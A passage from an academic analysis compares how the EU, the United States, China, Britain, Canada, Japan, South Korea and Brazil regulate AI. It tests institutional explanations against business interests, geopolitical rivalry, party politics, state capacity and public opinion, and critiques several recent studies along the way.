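National power does not explain these differences well. Schwab and colleagues ranked the jurisdictions by a mixture of economic weight, defence, computing resources and diplomacy. France came first and Japan third, but France had no binding rules of its own on general-purpose AI and Japan had none at all. Brazil ranked lower but had 18 of the 85 binding provisions, second only to the EU with 26.

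Brazil's provisions come from three measures on crime, the courts and elections. Two are resolutions, one by the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, and one by the Superior Electoral Court. Both bodies can make rules in their own fields without a vote in Congress, where the general AI bill has been pending. Veto-point theory would predict that the resolutions would be adopted before the bill, although they cover much less.

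Of the 144 public bodies named in the documents, 113 existed before they took on any work on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. This supports historical institutionalism, but the 53 ministries among the 144 add little to that support, because ministries would take part in AI policy under almost any theory. The 33 sector regulators and 15 data-protection authorities are better evidence, because governments could have given their AI work to new agencies.

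Using an existing regulator is quick because it already has powers over particular companies, and they already know how to report to it. Israel's authority on money laundering, for example, told the businesses it supervises to use their existing reports for suspicions that involve deepfakes or other generative AI. But nobody would have to report a model that failed badly without causing a suspicious transaction. Schwab and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that this reliance on existing bodies may explain why so many duties fall on the users of AI and so few on developers.

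### How fuzzy-set analysis works

Fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis is a method for explaining outcomes in samples too small for ordinary statistics. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed it partly to study causes that work only in combination. A researcher first scores how fully each country belongs to a set, such as "countries with strong AI research", where 1 means fully in, 0 means fully out, and 0.5 means neither in nor out. Turning raw data into these scores takes judgement, because the researcher must choose the cutoff between in and out.

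Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, used the method to explain why some states govern AI more centrally than others. They chose three possible causes: high income, strong AI research and development, and high ethical risk. The table gives their scores for eight states. The last column gives the lower of each state's scores for research and decentralisation, which measures how far the state belongs to both sets.

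| State | High income | Strong research | High ethical risk | Decentralised | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
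| Russia | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 3.38 | | 3.76 | 2.91 |

If strong research is enough to produce decentralised governance, every state should be at least as decentralised as it is strong in research. Consistency measures how nearly this holds. It is the overlap divided by the total for research, 2.91/3.38, or 0.86. Most of the shortfall comes from Singapore, which scores 0.52 for research but only 0.18 for decentralisation. Coverage, the overlap divided by the total for decentralisation, measures how much of the decentralisation strong research accounts for. It is 2.91/3.76, or 0.77.

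Countries also get scores for combinations of conditions. Germany's score for high income combined with strong research is 0.54, the lower of its scores for the two conditions. To score the absence of a condition, the researcher subtracts the condition's score from 1, so Germany's score for weak research is 0.46.

### What eight states can show

Sun and Chen found that high income combined with strong research leads to decentralised governance. They found two routes to centralised governance: high income with weak research, and weak research with high ethical risk. They argue that governments with a strong AI sector share authority with companies and local governments to keep innovation going, while those with a weak sector concentrate scarce resources.

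Three conditions that can each be present or absent allow eight combinations. With 0.5 as the dividing line between present and absent, the eight countries fall into only five of these. The United States and China share one, Germany and Singapore another, and France and Russia a third, while India and Brazil each have their own. Germany is decentralised and Singapore is not, and France and Russia also have opposite outcomes, so the three conditions cannot explain the difference within either pair. No country in the sample has strong research and low income, so the study provides no evidence of how such a country would govern AI.

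Sun and Chen's finding that high income is necessary for decentralised governance is especially weak. Seven of the eight states score above 0.5 on income, including three that are centralised, and a condition that nearly every state meets will look necessary for almost any outcome.

Sun and Chen's result for decentralised states also changed when they raised the minimum consistency from 0.80 to 0.85. The combination then included high ethical risk, and only the United States and China remained as clear examples. They acknowledge that the original result is not robust.

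Another problem is that a country with a large AI sector will tend to score well on both decentralisation and research, even if its government has delegated nothing. The decentralisation score includes the number of open AI models and datasets a country has released and the number of its developer communities, while the research score includes publications, patents, AI systems and supercomputers. The decentralisation score also includes the number of local AI policies, which favours large countries with many provinces over a city-state such as Singapore. This probably explains why China scores highest for decentralisation, although no company there can offer the public a chatbot until the national internet regulator accepts its filing.

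None of the three conditions is an institution, so the study does not test institutional theory. Yet Sun and Chen, citing Pierson, use institutions to interpret the results. They mention American federalism and China's practice of local experiments, and they point to Singapore's tradition of central planning to explain why Singapore did not fit. Federalism, an obvious institution to add, does not match their scores. They score the United States and Germany as decentralised but India, Brazil and Russia as centralised, although all five are federal. They also score China and France, which are unitary states, as decentralised. Either federalism matters less than expected or, more likely, the scores do not measure who has authority over AI.

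### Policy style and regulatory style

A government's policy style is its usual way of making policy, for example whether it tries to anticipate problems or waits for them to appear. Its regulatory style, a narrower concept, is how it writes and enforces rules. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, applied both concepts to the EU and the United States. They found that the EU tries to anticipate AI risks with a comprehensive set of rules, which makes the rules hard to adjust later. American legislators act when a specific risk is clearly present, or legislate one sector at a time.

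This is a fair description of the AI Act and of many state laws, but both the EU and the states have exceptions. Colorado's 2024 Act was broad and anticipatory, and the EU's ban on AI for intimate deepfakes was a quick reaction to a scandal.

Harcourt and colleagues also claim that the American approach is stricter in practice because its rules are easier to enforce. This is a useful challenge to judging regimes by the length of their statutes, but it is too early to tell whether the claim is right, since the EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet and Colorado's 2024 Act never did. Harcourt and colleagues add that American states have more room to learn from one another, though the evidence that they do so on AI is mixed so far.

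A regulatory style describes a pattern but doesn't explain what causes it. *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, lists four possible causes: the political economy of "digital empires", pressure groups, attitudes to risk, and the structure of federalism. The EU and the United States differ in all four, so comparing only those two cannot show which cause matters. Style could explain AI policy if a researcher first measured it in older fields, such as chemicals or privacy, and then used it to predict the AI rules. Even then, David Vogel's change of mind about fixed national styles is a reason for caution.

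### Which words appear near "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing mean different things when they say they want AI to be safe. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window through policy texts from 2023 to 2025, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and scored each pair. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart.

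The term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.52) in the EU texts and "robustness" (0.38) in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang also identified the terms most strongly linked to other well-connected terms. These were conformity assessment and notified bodies in the EU, education and employment in the United States, and generated content and labelling in China.

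They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They argue that international coordination fails because governments are regulating different things under the name "AI", and that rivalry alone does not explain the failure.

The evidence is much stronger for the EU than for the United States. A word used once falls within 15 successive 15-word windows. Guo and Zhang found "robustness" in only 15 windows of the American texts, and "reliability", the second-closest term, also in 15, so each word apparently occurred once. "Health" was in 975 windows of the EU texts, which means at least 65 uses. "Stability" was in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, or at least nine uses.

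The texts are also different types of document. The European ones include the AI Act, a statute that has to mention notified bodies often because it sets out their duties. The American ones include President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. The double meaning of *anquan* also accounts for some of the contrast with China. Since the study does not measure rivalry between states, it cannot show that rivalry is a weaker cause of failed coordination than the difference in meaning.

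### Strategies, shared laws and circular evidence

The plans a government announces can differ from the laws it passes. Djeffal and colleagues scored the EU at 0.51 as a regulatory state and 0.50 as a market-oriented one, but the Commission proposed the AI Act less than four months after their study period ended. Findings based on strategies therefore describe announced plans. The overlap between promotion and regulation and the absence of three neat blocs hold up well as findings about plans, but neither study can show that a country regulates lightly.

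The text of a rule can also mislead readers about its force. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, banks that ignore the central bank's guidance risk losing their licences. Counts of binding provisions therefore make both countries look more permissive than they are.

Countries that share a law do not provide independent evidence about what caused it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether countries with independent data-protection authorities are more likely to have a general AI statute. The 27 EU members all have both, but they count as one case, because EU law requires the authorities and the statute is the same AI Act in every country. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s about customs that neighbouring peoples had copied from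 one another.

The problem is serious for binding AI rules. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the Act's main effect is probably to take away member states' freedom to regulate AI themselves. The problem matters less for strategies. Fifteen of the 22 countries in the study by Djeffal and colleagues are EU members, but each government wrote its own strategy, even if the Commission had encouraged them all to do so. Nor does the problem undermine the six arrangements, because Schwab and colleagues separated what France and Germany had adopted themselves from what they had inherited. EU governments with quite different plans for AI ended up under one statute, so national plans explain little about the binding rules in any one member state.

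Circular evidence is the most damaging problem for institutional theory. Guo and Zhang say that a "legal-bureaucratic logic" shaped the EU's rules, but they look for that logic in the rules themselves. Nizza (2025), who also used computational text analysis to compare EU and American AI law, assumes that the EU is driven by "a tradition of normative constitutionalism". Differences in wording between the two bodies of law cannot show that such a tradition caused them, even though it may well exist, just as Europe's privacy laws cannot prove Du's "privacy-centric" tradition.

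The count of older regulators does not have this weakness, since anyone can check when an agency began and what powers it had without reading an AI law. However, most of the twenty jurisdictions, including some with very different rules, relied on existing bodies, so this reliance cannot explain why their rules differ. The choice of bodies might explain it. A researcher could test this by listing the regulators in each country that had the power to impose fines before 2020, then checking whether the first binding AI duties fell on the companies those regulators already supervised.

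## Comparing the cases: institutions against rival explanations

Eight AI regimes are too few for statistical analysis, but they are enough to show where an explanation fails. For example, if countries where people worry more about AI have weaker rules than countries where people worry less, public opinion is probably not the main cause of the differences in regulation.

All eight governments had real alternatives for at least part of their regime, so the table's last column covers only the other three checks: feedback, the difficulty of reversal, and the main rival explanation.

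| Jurisdiction | Binding AI rules | Scope | Enforcer | Start | Feedback; reversal; main rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | General statute | National authorities and AI Office | In stages, 2025–2028 | Strong in older product law; hardly tested; business interests |
| United States | In state laws, not in the federal accord | Particular uses and the largest developers | Mostly state authorities | Varies by state | Some in the states; easy for federal orders, harder for state laws; lobbying and change of president |
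| China | Yes | One kind of service at a time | Internet regulator | From March 2022 | Strong inside the regulator; not tried; the party's wish to control information |
| Britain | Only older laws that also cover AI | Sector by sector | Existing regulators | Principles from 2023 | Weak since 2023; not tried; American pressure |
| Canada | Only older laws that also cover AI | General bill lapsed | Existing regulators | None | Hardly any; easy; new prime minister |
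| Japan | No | General statute | None | June 2025 | Little; not tried; rivalry between states |
| South Korea | Yes, with small fines | General statute | Science and ICT ministry | January 2026, most fines later | Some in the ministry; easy to soften; rivalry between states |
| Brazil | For courts and elections | General bill pending | Data-protection authority, if the bill passes | General bill not in force | Some in the authority; too early; American pressure |

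Path dependence has the least support on the question of whether AI rules are hard to reverse. Biden's order, Colorado's Act and Canada's bill all disappeared without much difficulty, and most of the other regimes have not faced a serious attempt at repeal. Only American states' resistance to preemption looks like a growing obstacle to reversal. Rival explanations therefore need serious consideration.

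### Business interests and capture

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of citizens who each have little at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this argument to AI and adds that industry influence grows when a technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A regulator that cannot test a model itself, for instance, has to rely on what the developer tells it.

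Scholars call this influence regulatory capture, but they disagree about how broadly to define it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó uses the term for any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that standard, companies have captured nearly every AI law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing for ProMarket, use it more narrowly for rules that mostly reflect what business wants.

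One account describes regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government decides whether to pursue the evaders, and companies can then leave the market. Suppose a company earns €50 million a year in one country and €5 million in another, and complying with an audit rule would cost it €10 million in either. Its threat to leave is believable only in the smaller market. If this account is right, small countries will write lighter rules than large ones, and governments with national AI companies to protect will be lenient with them.

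Some of the evidence fits the explanation that domestic companies' interests shape AI regulation. France and Germany tried to spare their own AI companies from regulation in 2023, and Lancieri and colleagues describe Mistral's influence on the EU as partial capture. The University of Turku commentary notes that Chinese authorities have acted against counterfeit AI services, which protects companies such as DeepSeek.

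The value of a country's AI companies is a poor guide to how strictly it regulates them. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to figures cited by Prabhakar and colleagues. China imposes binding rules on its developers, while Britain, with about half as much investment to protect, has no AI statute. California has more leading AI companies than any other state and still passed a law on frontier developers. Most countries without such companies impose no comparable duties. Foreign companies also lobby, but an explanation based on their lobbying needs to account for when it succeeds. Google and Meta resisted Brazil's bill, but the Senate still passed a softened version.

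### Rivalry between states

*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that governments have an incentive to remove any barrier that could cost them national power. If so, we would expect them to loosen the rules for their own developers when they fear falling behind, and to restrict companies from rival states.

Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, describes one such restriction. In April 2024 the US Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok or face a ban. The same Congress failed to pass a general privacy or AI law. Its leaders had attached the TikTok measure to a foreign-aid package, which made it harder to block. Still, the case shows that legislators can overcome veto points to pass a digital law when enough of both parties see a foreign threat.

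Rivals may also come to resemble each other. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, compares governments by how much direct control the state has over AI and how concentrated private power is. China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's aims. CERRE argues that the US federal government has moved towards this model since 2025 because it wants influence over the whole industry to win the race with China. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, and they could benefit from the report's advice that the EU should moderate state control, though probably not from its call for more competition.

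China and the United States are more alike in ambition than in law. Rivalry does not explain why China's chatbot filings are compulsory while the American accord is voluntary. CERRE also groups Britain, Canada and Japan among "middle powers" that prefer non-binding rules because foreign companies hold most of the private power in AI. South Korea also depends on foreign frontier models, but it imposes binding duties.

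### The party in government

Parties answer to different voters and donors, so a new party in office should bring new rules. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, provide the broadest evidence on how parties differ over AI. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify 5,317 that connected AI with work and to code whether each speech treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what it proposed. They checked a sample by hand.

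Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80–86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right politicians mentioned opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally, but still proposed adoption and investment more often than restriction. Across all parties, 55.2% of proposals concerned adoption and investment, and 21.8% concerned regulation or restriction. Replacing a conservative government with a social democratic one may therefore change AI policy less than someone new to the subject would expect.

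Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did, after controlling for party family, country and year. Britain's Labour Party fits this pattern, since it promised binding rules in opposition and postponed them in office. But the finding is only a correlation, and speeches about jobs are an imperfect guide to laws on model safety.

The party difference is clearer in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found in surveys from 2022 and 2023 that Republican local officials supported government regulation of AI less than Democratic officials did.

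### State capacity

A government can enforce only what its staff understand and its budget covers. If capacity explains why countries regulate AI differently, rich governments with many specialists should write detailed binding rules, while others should issue guidance or copy a foreign law.

Singapore does not fit a resource-based explanation. Its government committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and is training thousands of specialists, yet its AI governance tools are non-binding. Prabhakar and colleagues compared Singapore with seven other jurisdictions. They left computing power, money and talent out of their policy scores because these resources make a commitment easier to carry out but don't determine what a government commits to.

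Capacity explains enforcement better. Huq cites a count by noyb, a campaign group that files privacy complaints, showing that national authorities had left about 85% of GDPR complaints undecided after five years. Delays involving national authorities also contributed to the postponement of the EU's AI Act. But capacity is only partly a rival explanation to institutions, because historical institutionalists treat the staff and skills of existing agencies as part of a country's legacy.

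### Public opinion

Elected politicians have a reason to give voters the rules they want. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to find out which rules they preferred. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Varying all three at once let the researchers measure how much each affected the choice.

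People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as the other two gaps. This preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences least, even among Americans, and that left-right ideology did not affect which designs people preferred. Brazilians slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves, although their Senate had passed a bill that relies on public regulators.

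Other surveys also suggest that public opinion is a poor predictor of AI regulation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found in 2025 that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans, yet South Korea has a general AI statute and the United States does not. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere, but none of these countries has a general AI statute.

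At present, public opinion explains neither the strictness nor the scope of AI regulation well. Opinion may matter only when voters care enough to change their vote, but these surveys can't test this because they measure what people prefer, not how they would trade AI policy against taxes or health care.

### The three models in *Digital Empires*

Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, explains the differences by ideas. In an excerpt from *Digital Empires*, Bradford (2024) distinguishes three "varieties of digital capitalism" and attributes them to different economic theories, political ideologies and cultural identities. The American model is market-driven and meant to protect free speech and innovation from government. Under China's state-driven model, the state uses technology for growth and political control. Under the EU's rights-driven model, governments must protect people's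 rights against both companies and the state. Bradford concedes that each jurisdiction mixes all three models, but argues that each tends to fall back on its own principle when it faces a hard trade-off.

Huq objects that this concession makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as an exception. In 2022 the supposedly market-driven United States authorised about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, plus a 25% tax credit. The European treaties of the 1950s set out to integrate markets and did not mention individual rights. Huq concludes that "market-driven" and "rights-driven" are too "baggy" to explain much. *No Fate But What We Make* (Schoch, 2026) likewise found that American, European and Chinese policy documents use different words for increasingly similar concepts.

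Huq finds Bradford's account of the Chinese model more convincing, because digital surveillance in China built on a party organisation and security agencies that had watched the population for decades. Researchers can check this institutional explanation without looking at any digital law. Bradford's account is strongest where such independent evidence exists.

Huq proposes interests instead of ideas as the explanation. In this view, governments serve an elite that spans the state and large companies, within limits set by military and economic conflict. But "elite interests" can be just as vague as ideas. They could explain a TikTok ban, chip subsidies or a voluntary safety accord equally well, unless someone first specifies who belongs to the elite and what its members want.

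The three labels still describe some recent events well. A market-driven government might be expected to sign an accord under which companies mostly check themselves. It would be less likely to threaten states with lawsuits over their AI laws or bring back government safety reviews, and a rights-driven EU would be less likely to postpone protection for job applicants. CERRE says the book is already dated but keeps the "digital empire" metaphor.

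### Varieties of capitalism

In *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Peter Hall and David Soskice offered a more specific explanation of national differences, based on how companies coordinate with workers, investors and one another. Companies in liberal market economies rely mainly on competition, contracts and their own managers, while those in coordinated market economies depend more on lasting relationships outside the market.

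A German manufacturer and its American competitor may respond differently to a slump. The German company trains apprentices to a standard that employers and unions negotiated, and borrows from a bank it has dealt with for years. Because the bank is willing to wait for returns, the company can keep its skilled workers, which makes the training worthwhile. The American company raises money from shareholders who expect quick results, so it lays workers off and hires again later, and has less reason to pay for long training. In each country, each arrangement makes the others more useful, which economists call institutional complementarity. Companies tend to defend public policies that support their way of working.

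Hall and Soskice's theory can be extended to AI, although they were not writing about it. Coordinated economies have industry associations and standards committees that can negotiate a general statute and fill in the details. Under the theory, liberal economies would be more likely to rely on competition, lawsuits and rules for particular problems.

| Country | Type of economy | General AI statute in 2026 |
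|---|---|---|
| United States | Liberal | No |
| Britain | Liberal | No |
| Canada | Liberal | No, but the government proposed one |
| Ireland | Liberal | Yes, through the EU |
| Germany | Coordinated | Yes, through the EU |
| Japan | Coordinated | Yes, without penalties |
| South Korea | Usually grouped with Japan | Yes |
| Switzerland | Coordinated | No |

The pattern is weaker than it first appears. Ireland and Germany have different types of economy but the same statute, because both belong to the EU. Switzerland, a coordinated economy outside the EU, decided in February 2025 to amend sector laws instead of preparing a general one. Canada has a liberal economy, but its Liberal government proposed a general statute. China and Brazil fall outside the original classification, which covered rich democracies.

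Japan raises a deeper problem for the theory, because a coordinated economy may not need binding law if associations and ministries can persuade companies to cooperate. The theory could therefore predict either a strong AI statute or a weak one, and it cannot explain why Japan and South Korea differ.

The classification of the United States as a liberal economy is also open to question. *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020*, a 2025 study, notes that Soskice later moved the United States out of that group and into a new third category. More categories would describe the countries better, but with so few cases, nearly every country could end up in its own category.

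Hall and Soskice's theory better explains how the EU works out its rules. Companies negotiate technical standards in committees, much as the theory would predict for a coordinated economy. Because the theory is an institutional one, its failures count against one account of which institutions matter, not against institutional explanations in general.

### Where the explanations disagree

Biden and Trump governed under the same constitution, so it cannot explain why their policies differed. Party and business interests explain the difference better. Lancieri and colleagues read Trump's order of January 2025 as siding with the commercial interests of the American AI industry. Institutions explain only why both presidents relied on executive orders and voluntary agreements. But neither the party in office nor the constitution had changed when Trump brought back safety reviews in 2026, so growing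 alarm about the models explains that reversal better than any fixed interest or institution.

Party explanations fit Britain and Canada poorly. The Canadian Liberals proposed a general AI statute under Trudeau and abandoned it under Carney, while in Britain, Conservative and Labour governments both left AI to existing regulators. Public opinion does not explain the two countries' different approaches any better, since people in both are unusually nervous about AI. Canada's weak privacy law may explain why its government proposed a statute, but not why it abandoned it, since the privacy law had not changed.

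The institutional explanation works best for Japan and South Korea, where only the South Korean law has binding duties. Both countries have coordinated economies and want to catch up with the United States and China, so varieties of capitalism and rivalry between states predict similar laws. Conservatives held the executive in both countries when the laws passed, but had no majority in the South Korean Assembly or the Japanese lower house. South Korea's communications officials and human-rights commission help explain why its law differs. Party strength is still a possible cause, because progressives had a majority of their own in the South Korean Assembly, while Japan's opposition was divided.

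### What institutions settle and what they leave open

In these cases, institutions are the best explanation for the legal form of AI rules, the choice of enforcer and the template officials started from. Lobbying and rivalry may explain why the EU and China softened their rules, but not why the EU relies on CE marks and China on filings with an internet regulator.

Institutions constrain a country's regulatory procedures and choice of enforcers much more than the strictness, timing or direction (tightening or loosening) of its rules. The EU, China and South Korea all softened their rules or delayed enforcement while keeping the same basic procedures and mostly the same enforcers.

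A likely reason is that legal form is harder to change than strictness. Legislators can halve a fine or move a deadline by rewriting one line. To replace self-assessment with a licence, they would need new inspectors, forms and procedures, and companies would have to learn them. In the earlier model of switching, the cost of leaving is high for legal form and low for strictness. If this is right, governments under pressure will change fines and dates first and leave the form alone unless few people have adapted to it. Colorado fits this prediction, because it replaced the main duties of its 2024 Act before companies had to comply with them.

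The division is not perfect. Brazilian senators took the ceiling on fines from the 2018 data-protection law, so an older institution helped determine how strict the new bill was. Legal form can also affect timing, as it did when the EU waited for technical standards.
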